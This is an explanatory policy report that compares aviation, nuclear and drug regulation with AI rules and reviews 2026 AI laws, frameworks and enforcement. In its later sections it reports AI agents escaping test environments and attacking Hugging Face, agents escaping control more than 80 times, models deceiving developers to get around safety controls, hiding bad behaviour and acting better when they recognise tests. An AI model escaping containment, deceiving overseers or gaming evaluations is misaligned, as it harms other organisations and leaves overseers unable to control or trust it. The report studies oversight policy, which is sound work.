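Amodei and Carlsmith both point to older industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicines, as models for AI rules. In all three, a company needs the government's permission before the public relies on its product. Regulators have worked this way for decades, long enough to see whether people became safer and whether costs rose, but it is harder to say how much the rules caused either change.

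### Airliners

In the US, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner's design before the aircraft can carry passengers. The manufacturer uses calculations, ground tests and test flights to show that the aircraft meets detailed standards. The FAA says certifying a new type can take five to nine years. It also licenses pilots and mechanics and checks how airlines maintain their aircraft.

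If an airliner crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board, an agency separate from the FAA, works out why. Its investigators go to the site, read the flight and maintenance records and interview staff. The board cannot make rules, as *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) points out, so the FAA has to turn the board's findings into new requirements. This split lets investigators criticise the FAA's rules without criticising their own work.

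Flying has become much safer. The table gives worldwide figures from MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, which reports research by MIT professor Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra.

| Period | Passenger boardings for each death |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million |

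The risk has roughly halved every decade, and by 2018–22 it was 39 times lower than at the start. Barnett suggests several causes, including equipment that helps pilots avoid collisions, extensive training, and the work of the FAA and the safety board. He doesn't measure how much each contributed.

In the US, Europe and other countries with the best air safety records, about one boarding in 80 million ended in death in 2018–22. In the countries with the worst records, the rate was 36.5 times higher, or about one in 2.2 million. Airlines everywhere buy mostly the same Boeing and Airbus models, so aircraft design probably explains little of that gap. Training, maintenance and inspection probably explain more, and governments regulate all three. But richer countries also have better airports and newer aircraft, so the gap doesn't reflect regulation alone.

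The airline industry kept growing under these rules. Airlines carried about 4.5 billion passengers in 2019, more than ten times as many as in 1970. Nobody can count the aircraft that manufacturers never designed because certifying them would have taken too long.

### A warning that reached only one airline

In October 1974, the crew of a United Airlines flight approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood when they could safely descend and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

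The government responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects reports of near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers. NASA runs the system on the FAA's behalf and keeps the reports confidential, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). NASA has no power to discipline pilots, so they have less to fear from reporting their own mistakes. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) adds that people who report avoid disciplinary action unless they were grossly negligent.

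It is difficult to say how many lives this system saved, because so many things in aviation improved at once. But the TWA crash shows how it could save them, since someone already knew about the danger and passing on the warning would have taken almost no effort.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf. It also gives new versions of existing aircraft a lighter review, and it treated the Boeing 737 MAX as a new version of a design it had first certified in 1967.

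Boeing had added software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was pointing up too steeply. Late in development, Boeing made the software more powerful without making sure that the FAA's reviewers understood the change. The pilots' manual didn't mention the software.

In October 2018, false readings from the sensor caused a Lion Air flight to crash off Indonesia. An FAA analysis then estimated that the MAX could have up to 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The agency told airlines to remind pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Less than five months later, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed for the same reason. The two crashes killed 346 people, and the FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months.

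Delegation failed because the people who understood the software best worked for the company that wanted quick approval. An AI regulator would depend at least as much on developers' staff, which is a reason to prefer Amodei's embedded evaluators, because they would be outsiders. The grounding cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, so the company had a strong financial reason to be careful, and it still made these mistakes. That is a reason to doubt that liability alone would make AI companies cautious.

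The crashes are not evidence that certification as a whole fails. Both fall within 2018–22, which is still the safest period in the table.

### Reactors after Three Mile Island

Until 1975 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. Congress then moved regulation to a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A company needed a permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it, so it could spend years on construction and then have to alter the plant before switching it on.

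In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released some radiation and cost billions of dollars, but researchers have detected no deaths from it. The operators had misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission concentrated on redesigning control rooms and training operators. It also inspected plants more often, demanded more detailed reports of abnormal events and, in the late 1980s, kept several plants shut for years because it considered them unsafe.

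Electricity companies set up an inspection body of their own, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). By the end of 1980 it included every company running or building a reactor in the US. INPO inspects plants, accredits training programmes and tells each member what has gone wrong at the others. By 1985 it had more than 400 employees and a budget of $44 million a year. The industry had 12 full-scale control-room simulators in 1979 and 71 in 1988.

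The effect is hard to measure because meltdowns are so rare. Around 100 American reactors have run for more than 40 years since Three Mile Island without another meltdown, which is roughly 4,000 reactor-years. If the true risk were one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing none in that time.

David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*, used unplanned shutdowns instead. Most of these begin when a safety system suddenly stops the reactor, which strains the equipment and can lead to other failures. They collected data on 5,349 periods of operation at 47 plants from 1976 to 1991, and allowed for the time since each plant's last refuelling and the length of its last shutdown. The average risk of an unplanned shutdown was 20% lower in 1980–85 than before the reforms, and 49% lower in 1986–91. The worst plants improved most, and none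 became significantly worse.

The study compares plants with their own past, so it can't separate the effect of the NRC's work from that of INPO's or of operators' growing experience. Companies also have a financial incentive to prevent problems, because they lose money whenever a reactor stops. The economist Catherine Hausman studied reactors that had been sold to companies that sell electricity on the open market (London School of Economics blog, 2014). Fires, radiation exposure and unplanned power changes fell at those plants compared with others. The same agency regulated both groups, so changes in ownership and incentives probably improved safety too, though Hausman's estimates are imprecise because such events are rare.

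In *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), NEI, the industry's lobby group, credits the plants' safety culture, the NRC and INPO together. This account is self-interested, but it fits the evidence better than giving all the credit to one of them. INPO still works closely with the government. It and the NRC jointly prepared the agency's nuclear safety report, *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026).

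David and colleagues' data also show why unplanned shutdowns can be a misleading measure of safety. Of the 47 plants they studied, Three Mile Island 1 had the lowest estimated risk of an unplanned shutdown before the reforms, so a regulator who used shutdowns to choose which sites to inspect would have gone there last. The reactor that melted down stood next to it and had the same owner, but was too new to be in the study.

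### What made American reactors expensive

American reactors finished in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build. In the late 1970s, reactors of the same types normally took 150 to 200 months, according to Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* Construction costs before interest rose from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity to nearly $11,000.

How much of this the regulator caused is disputed. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary of its researchers' work on 349 reactors in seven countries, reports that costs rose far more in the US than elsewhere and fell steadily in South Korea. It therefore rejects the idea that nuclear power naturally becomes more expensive. If that is right, something specific to the US raised costs there, and regulation is an obvious candidate.

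In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (2016), Koomey, Hultman and Grubler object that these figures leave out interest, which is a large cost when construction takes a decade. They also say that South Korea's numbers come from its nuclear utility and were not independently audited, and that costs rose in almost every other country from the 1970s. They agree that new rules after Three Mile Island added to costs, but point out that 40% of all American reactor cancellations came before the accident.

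*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) is the most careful attempt to separate the causes of rising costs. It examines the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in after an accident, whose cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. It attributes about 30% of the increase to safety inspections and checks that interfered with building work, and about another 30% to design changes. Most of the rest came from falling productivity with no direct link to a rule. In one survey, workers on nuclear sites were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because materials or tools were missing, work areas were overcrowded or different crews got in each other's way.

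Some of the design changes were also meant to improve safety, so the share due to safety could be as high as 60%. But Eash-Gates and colleagues' main calculation covers a building that accounts for only 3% to 4% of a plant's cost, so neither figure may apply to the whole reactor.

Changes in the rules may have done more damage than their strictness. A 1988 government database, which Eash-Gates and colleagues cite, lists work that builders had to redo because designs kept changing to meet new requirements. But delay wasn't inevitable under the NRC, since the Breakthrough Institute notes that the St. Lucie 2 reactor in Florida took six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt. Frequent revision of the rules seems to have been very expensive for reactor builders, which is a problem for AI regulation because the speed of AI development is a reason to revise its rules often.

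### The lives lost to coal

When a company cancelled a reactor or took ten years longer to build it, people still used electricity, much of it from coal. *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017) argues that the shift from fossil fuels to nuclear power was well under way in the 1960s and that the world lost substantial benefits when it stalled.

Delaying a nuclear reactor could cause many deaths if coal supplies the power instead. Estimates for European power stations suggest that coal causes around 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, almost all from air pollution. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so each year of delay to a reactor that would have replaced coal would lead to roughly 200 deaths. A ten-year delay would lead to about 2,000, far more than the Three Mile Island accident caused.

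That number overstates how many people safety rules killed. Demand for electricity grew more slowly than companies had expected in the 1970s, so some of the cancelled reactors would have had no coal to replace. Rules caused only part of the delay, and some of them may have prevented a worse accident, which would have stopped even more construction. Governments could also have saved many of these lives by regulating coal more strictly. Still, the NRC's job was to make reactors safe, and nobody required it to count deaths from coal smoke. An AI agency with the same narrow duty would have little reason to consider what people would use instead of the models it blocked.

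### Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

Thalidomide was a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and later in dozens of other countries. Pregnant women took it for morning sickness, and it left around 10,000 babies with missing or deformed limbs.

The US almost entirely escaped the birth defects that thalidomide caused in Europe. When a company applied to sell the drug in the US in September 1960, an older law already let the FDA, which regulates medicines, reject a drug if the evidence did not show it was safe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, kept asking for better evidence and had still not approved the drug when reports of the birth defects emerged in late 1961. Some American women still took it, because the company had given it to doctors for experimental use.

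Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which it had first considered as a way to stop companies from overcharging for useless drugs. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The amendments also gave the FDA control over how companies tested drugs on people and removed the 180-day limit on its reviews.

Thalidomide is therefore good evidence for the law that already existed, but much weaker evidence for the 1962 law that followed. An article from the Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, quotes two drug researchers who thought the 1962 rules would not have kept thalidomide off the American market. It also argues that the FDA would probably have approved the drug eventually.

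If so, Americans were protected because the review took long enough for the harm to appear elsewhere. This is one of the clearest cases in which delay alone saved people, and it worked because the harm was limited to those who took the drug. A country that waited before using a new AI model could similarly learn from mistakes made abroad, but waiting would not protect it from a foreign system that escaped human control.

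### Peltzman's missing drugs

*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) examines the 1962 law using counts of drugs made from chemicals that had never been sold as medicines. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 such drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

To estimate how much of the fall the law caused, Peltzman used pre-1963 data to model the number of new drugs each year, based on the size of the market and the number of drugs already on sale. The model predicted about 41 a year for the period after the law, so he attributed the entire fall to the law. He concluded that patients lost far more by going without useful drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones. He put the net loss at the equivalent of a 5% to 10% tax on all their spending on medicines.

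Peltzman fitted his model to only 15 years of data, which is too little to support such a firm conclusion. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, and his estimate assumes that it would soon have recovered. Thalidomide could also have made companies and doctors more cautious without any new law. Peltzman's own comparison with Britain implies that the US introduced 54% fewer new drugs in 1966–71 than if it had kept pace, a smaller shortfall than the 66% or so implied by his model. He thinks the British comparison understates the loss, because many of the companies selling drugs in Britain also had to satisfy the FDA.

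McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on the paper in the same journal. According to a 1977 essay in the Cato Institute's archive, policy specialists gave attempts to weigh the law's costs and benefits an "exceedingly chilly reception". Even the lower estimate is a very large effect. Drug development also became slower and more expensive. An older Cato Institute article reports that by 1976 a new drug cost about $24 million to develop, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, and that development time had grown from a couple of years to most of a decade.

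Peltzman's paper deliberately leaves out the law's effect on drug safety, so it doesn't show whether the amendments prevented more deaths by keeping dangerous drugs off the market than they caused by delaying good ones. Such delays can cause a very large number of deaths. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that faster approval of vaccines in 2020 brought "unprecedented net benefits".

### Faster reviews after 1992

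In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies a fee for reviewing their drugs, and the agency used the money to work faster. Congress also set target dates for the FDA's decisions and made renewal of the fees depend partly on whether the agency met them. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

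A study led by Daniel Carpenter of Harvard University tested whether the deadlines made drugs less safe. Of 313 drugs the FDA approved between 1993 and 2004, it approved 97 within two months of the deadline. About 14% of those later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of the rest. CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* mentions Vioxx, a painkiller its maker withdrew in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

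The FDA replied with its own figures, in which the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. The researchers rechecked their work and stood by it. Their percentages represent about 14 drugs in one group and 6 in the other, so classifying a few drugs differently could change the result substantially.

Carpenter's comparison suggests that officials make worse decisions when a deadline is about to expire. It does not compare quick reviews with slow ones, and it suggests that a regulator could work faster at less risk if it had more staff and no fixed deadline. An AI law that required an agency to approve or block a model within 60 days would create the same deadline pressure, and reviewers would have less evidence than the FDA gets from trials on patients.

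### How much of this applies to AI

All these regulators learned from failures that society survived. After a fatal plane crash, investigators can study the wreckage, and thousands of similar aircraft can be fixed. Society has also survived AI failures so far. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI could study what its agents had done, and other developers could check their own systems. If humans permanently lost control of AI, nobody would be able to study the failure or check other systems.

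Suppose a fault in training makes AI agents occasionally break out of a test environment, one breakout in 1,000 leads to a catastrophe, and engineers need to see five breakouts to find the fault. If five developers have the same fault and don't share incidents, there will be 25 breakouts before they have all fixed it, with a 2.5% chance of catastrophe. Sharing incidents reduces this to five breakouts and a 0.5% chance. But if agents become so capable that one breakout in five leads to a catastrophe, the chance is 67% even with sharing. Sharing incidents therefore helps most while models are too weak to do irreversible harm.

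Regulators in the older industries also had tests that measured harm more directly. Drug trials measure how many patients recover and how many fall ill. Unplanned shutdowns were a less direct measure of reactor safety, and they did not predict Three Mile Island. AI tests have the same weakness and, unlike a reactor, a model may also behave better because it recognises the test.

AI models are also replaced much faster than nuclear reactors. After a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the NRC took until 1980 to issue new fire rules. The rules were still useful because reactors run for decades. Five years after an AI incident, developers will have replaced the model involved many times. Lessons about how to secure a data centre or check whether training rewards cheating could last longer than lessons about one model's behaviour.

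The evidence for safety cases is also weaker than their supporters sometimes imply. According to Buhl and colleagues, companies began using them after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, when it became clear that following a list of design rules did not make engineers think about a system's overall safety. Most practitioners consider safety cases effective, but there is little direct evidence that they prevent accidents, and critics say they give false reassurance. For more dangerous AI systems, Buhl and colleagues say researchers still have to invent the safety techniques that a good case would describe.

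INPO is only a partial model for AI companies that prefer to supervise themselves. In both industries, an accident at one company could turn the public against all of them. But most American electricity companies in 1980 had a local monopoly, so they lost nothing by telling each other how they ran their reactors, whereas AI companies compete for the same customers and guard their training methods. The NRC also inspected INPO's members.

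*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews how scholars use nuclear history and finds that those who write about domestic safety rules are fairly optimistic that AI regulation can build on proven methods. But of these methods, approval before use has the weakest case for transfer to AI, because it needs a standard that aligned systems pass and misaligned ones fail, and no such standard exists.

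### Incident reporting for AI

Incident reporting can work without that standard. A developer can report that its model attacked another company without knowing how to prove a model safe. Reporting also doesn't delay anyone's next model, so it does little harm if the danger turns out to be small.

People who investigate AI incidents may have an advantage over aviation investigators, because a developer can keep a complete log of what an AI agent wrote and did, while an airliner carries only two flight recorders. If several developers use similar training methods, a fault that one developer finds may well exist in the others' systems, just as a faulty part is present in every aircraft of the same model.

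Existing collections of AI incidents are a poor substitute. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes a public database whose entries include a patrol robot driving away homeless people and a helpline chatbot recommending diets to people with eating disorders. These cases are so different that few companies could learn much from both, and the database has no investigators. A system for a handful of frontier developers, with a much narrower definition of an incident, would collect cases more relevant to all of them but would still need investigators.

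*Beyond Training* (2026) concludes from aviation that governments should separate incident reporting from liability, and that investigators should be independent of both the companies and the regulator. Otherwise companies tend to hide incidents and regulators tend to politicise them. American courts do not admit the safety board's conclusions about the cause of a crash in lawsuits for damages, but victims can sue using other evidence. An AI law could similarly protect incident reports while still making developers pay for harm when they are careless, as Amodei wants.

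A stronger reason for doubt is that AI developers can't report bad behavior they haven't noticed, and they may not notice it, especially if the model is good at hiding it. A pilot who nearly hits a mountain knows it. Another is that the NASA system works because individual pilots report their own mistakes. An engineer at an AI company would usually be reporting on an employer, and would need protection from being fired as well as from the regulator.

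Investigators would also often fail to find a cause. They can see in a log that an agent broke its instructions, but they can't examine its goals the way they can examine a cracked engine part. They may then recommend better barriers and monitoring instead of a way to align the next model. And if an incident revealed a way to attack computer networks, the government might keep the recommendations secret, so other developers couldn't learn from them.

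Someone also has to act on the reports. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA knew the cause and had an estimate of how many more crashes to expect, but still let the MAX fly. An AI agency that could collect reports but not order a company to stop using a model would depend on the company to make that decision correctly.

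## What AI rules have changed so far

Several governments have recently passed laws regulating frontier AI developers. California's took effect in January 2026, and the European Union could not enforce its own until August. The evidence about their effects covers less than a year and mostly concerns what companies publish rather than how their models behave.

### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but for the first year the European Commission couldn't penalise them for ignoring it. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission can investigate developers, order them to correct problems and fine them. It can also restrict access to a model, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026),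 and a fine can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most advanced models must address the risk of large-scale harm. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the Commission counts loss of control among these harms, along with cyberattacks, manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents.

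A voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details, and companies that follow it have a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Soares reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed all of it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta did not sign but must still obey the Act.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what following the Code might involve. METR wrote it for an imaginary developer, basing it mostly on the Code and partly on California's law. The developer starts assessing risks when it begins a model's main training run. It then runs quick tests at set points, such as each time the model's effective computing power doubles, before more staff get access, and before the model gets new tools. It makes a full assessment before putting the model on the market, and repeats it at least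 every six months for its most capable model.

The part on loss of control comes closest to addressing alignment. The developer has to consider whether its model tends to deceive people, seek power or resist changes to its goals. It may continue only if the remaining risk is acceptable, but it judges that itself. METR adds that it doesn't believe its own example would reduce risks to an acceptable level.

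California's SB 53 relies more on disclosure. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), large frontier developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report on each new or substantially changed model before deploying it. Every three months, they must also send the state's emergency office a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

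The EU can fine a company with €50 billion in yearly sales up to €1.5 billion, while California can fine it at most $1 million per violation, or about ten minutes of its sales.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has also passed a law for frontier developers, SB 315. National Law Review expects state laws, including those of New York and Illinois, to remain the standard companies must meet, because Congress is now unlikely to override them.

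President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is not a law, on 29 September 2026. Each company promised to set up internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee all three. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* gives the text, in which the companies promise to monitor "the capabilities and alignment" of their models during training and deployment. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and define alignment in its own way.

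| | Training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act with the Code | Risk assessment starts with the main training run | Tests before wider access or new tools, in METR's example | Full assessment first |
| California's SB 53 | Covered only through the company's own framework | Risk summary to the state every three months | Public report first |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Company monitors capability and alignment | No separate promise | Company monitors capability and alignment |

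Neither law requires a developer to spend a set amount of money, staff time or compute on alignment research, and neither does the Accord. They may still encourage some of this research, because better tests would make a company's risk assessment more convincing. But a company can comply using today's imperfect tests, so the incentive is much weaker than it would be under a law that required an approved safety case.

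### Safety frameworks before and after the Code

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, has the most direct evidence that the laws changed what companies do. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine AI companies up to 3 June, and seven outside experts graded the companies. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that these frameworks had "weak teeth".

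The companies' frameworks now cover more kinds of risk. Meta's first framework, from February 2025, dealt only with cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. By mid-2026 Meta had added loss of control. Google DeepMind added manipulation and expanded its coverage of misalignment. These changes match the Code's list of risks, though Meta hasn't signed the Code. But DeepMind's February 2025 framework already discussed models that deceive their developers, five months before the Commission published the final Code. Drafts of the Code were circulating by then, so it may have had some influence on that version too.

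Coverage of internal use has also improved, though less evenly. DeepMind's updated framework includes it, but the Future of Life Institute still recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of using a model internally before rather than after most of its staff have access.

Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta had pledged to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold, but all four have since weakened or withdrawn the pledge. Anthropic did so in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Some companies made their pledges depend on what competitors do. SB 53 did not prevent this, because it requires a large developer to publish and apply a framework but lets the company decide whether to promise a pause. The law may even discourage such promises, since a company that can be fined for breaking its framework has a reason to promise less in it. But the companies' own explanation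 for the change, competition, is at least as plausible.

The institute's grades show no general improvement. Of the eight companies it had also graded the previous winter, only Meta's grade rose. Grades fell for OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai, and the other three stayed the same. Mistral, a French company that had signed the whole Code, came last of the nine, and the institute urged it to publish a full safety framework. Mistral may have given the EU an unpublished framework, since by METR's reading, the Code calls for public summaries only where necessary.

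These grades are a rough guide at best. Signing the Code is one of the institute's 37 indicators, so it counts toward a company's grade even if the company changed nothing else. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 public statement on superintelligence, which measures its politics more than its safety work. The experts also chose their own weights, and the latest edition added two indicators on harms and military use that could have lowered some grades.

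### Enforcement so far

The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the 29th. In some of the requests, the office asked how developers keep their models secure, use independent evaluators and monitor models already on the market. The Commission hasn't named the companies that received these requests, but a senior official reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The office also asked more than 30 other companies about copyright and training data.

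Such requests come before any formal case. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can run its own evaluation of the model. By early December the Commission had not announced any fine under these rules or any order to change or withdraw a frontier model.

The July attack on Hugging Face was a poor start for enforcement, though it is too early to call enforcement weak. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped lead the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog. Fining an American company would also be politically damaging. After the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Before August, a group of researchers and campaigners told the Commission that the rules would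 lose credibility if it never used its penalties.

The strongest government action against a frontier model relied on an older kind of law. In June 2026, within days of Fable 5's public release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend the model. The Future of Life Institute reports that the department used an export-control directive and cited national security, and that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. This is the clearest case of a government rule holding back a release, but the reason was the models' capabilities, not their alignment. An order that only removes a model from public use still lets its developer use it to build the next one.

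California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, served OpenAI with a subpoena in September and sued the company on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the suit as the first by a state over the cyberattacks. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape, and misled the public about its safeguards.

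OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the state was singling out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has found. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims.

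The complaint's caption cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than SB 53. The unfair-competition law also covers conduct that other laws forbid, so SB 53 could still be relevant. The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. That is far too little to change how a large AI company behaves unless the court counts a huge number of violations. The state also wants a court order to make testing safe, and this order matters much more because it would apply to work inside the company.

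Florida's attorney general similarly asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight, as Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports. If judges grant orders like these, states could regulate AI training without passing new laws. Judges would then have to decide what counts as safe training, which researchers disagree about.

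### A gap in California's incident rule

The California investigation has already produced an admission by OpenAI, cited in the complaint, that its agents escaped its control more than 80 times during testing. The figure counts losses of control that OpenAI itself reported, not confirmed attacks on other companies. The state says OpenAI refused to give details of most of the incidents.

SB 53 had required developers to report critical incidents since January, but the state still needed a subpoena. One likely reason is how the law defines a critical incident. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. An incident also counts if a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, which might cover some of the 80 cases but probably not all.

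Another reason is that the time limit for reporting starts only when the developer discovers the incident, and OpenAI says it learned about the Hugging Face attack days later, from Hugging Face. Reuters reports that AI companies have often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers found them. SB 53 reports go to the state, so officials may have known about some of these cases before the public did.

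Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI asked the state to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation, so that developers would catch behavior that could lead to break-ins at other companies' systems. This would fix much of the problem, because developers would have to look for incidents as well as report the ones they happen to find.

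### Separating the laws from the July attack

The Hugging Face attack can't explain the fuller frameworks that the Future of Life Institute found in 2026, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, more than a month before the attack. The deadlines probably explain part of the change, since the new content closely follows the Code's list of risks. But the leading American companies had written frameworks voluntarily before any law required them, and they would have had to update them anyway as their models improved.

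Most of the changes after July look like responses to the incidents. OpenAI said that, in response to the attack, it was isolating its test environments better and "investing significantly more" in stopping misaligned behaviour. On 16 September it published new rules for disclosing incidents. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic were voluntary. Politicians reacted too. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two bills on AI safeguards and an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for AI agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

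The EU gained its enforcement powers within weeks of the attack, so the effects of the two are almost impossible to separate from August onwards. A company that hired an outside evaluator in September might have been worried about the Commission, another breakout, the lawsuits or its customers.

Outside testing seems to have grown. The Future of Life Institute credits OpenAI with broader evaluations and a wider range of outside testers, and Anthropic has committed to third-party audits. The Code encourages companies to use independent evaluators. But there is no count of outside tests before and after the law, or measure of how much access the testers had. The answers to the AI Office's questions could provide this information if the Commission publishes them.

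There is even less evidence on staff and spending. Five months after SB 53 took effect, the Future of Life Institute found no sign that xAI had a meaningful safety team, though the law doesn't require one. OpenAI hasn't attributed its extra spending to a law, and companies rarely publish safety budgets that outsiders could compare from year to year.

This evidence shows that companies wrote fuller documents, probably used more outside testers and answered some questions from officials. It doesn't show that any law has made a model better aligned, because a company could do all of that without changing its models' goals. In the institute's separate grades for plans to prevent the worst outcomes, no company scored above D+ and six of the nine failed.

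To detect an effect from these laws, researchers could run the same tests for deception and rule-breaking on models from before and after each law, and compare companies that the laws cover with companies they don't. But models that recognise tests could distort the results, and better training methods could spread between companies regardless of the law. The lack of such comparisons doesn't show that the laws have failed, because SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and companies trained many of their current models before the EU could fine anyone.

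### Congress after the midterm elections

As of December 2026, the US has no federal law that specifically regulates frontier AI development. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that several bills are circulating in Congress, with no consensus on what a final law should contain.

The November elections changed who will decide on federal AI rules when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for Republicans, and hold 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate.

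*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a guide from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes many of the proposals. The table shows the main ones relevant to alignment. Details of the Cantwell plan come from National Law Review, and those of the Trahan revision come from Lau and colleagues.

| Proposal | What it would add | What it would reach |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Incident reports, independent audits, emergency orders to stop dangerous work | Development, internal use and deployment |
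| Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act | Audits and disclosure when AI systems help build new models | Automated AI research inside companies |
| Cantwell's framework | Enforceable federal standards, audits before release, incident reports | Mainly release |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A working way to shut systems down, and government power to order it | Systems already running |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A ban on releasing superintelligence, and a pause until a new federal agency exists | Development and release |

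The FRONTIER Act would be the biggest change with a realistic chance of bipartisan support. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, introduced it in June 2026, and it now has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a company's development or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". No current American AI law gives a federal official that power over models a company hasn't released. Using this power against a misaligned model would be difficult because officials would need evidence of the danger before the model did any damage, and tests may not provide it.

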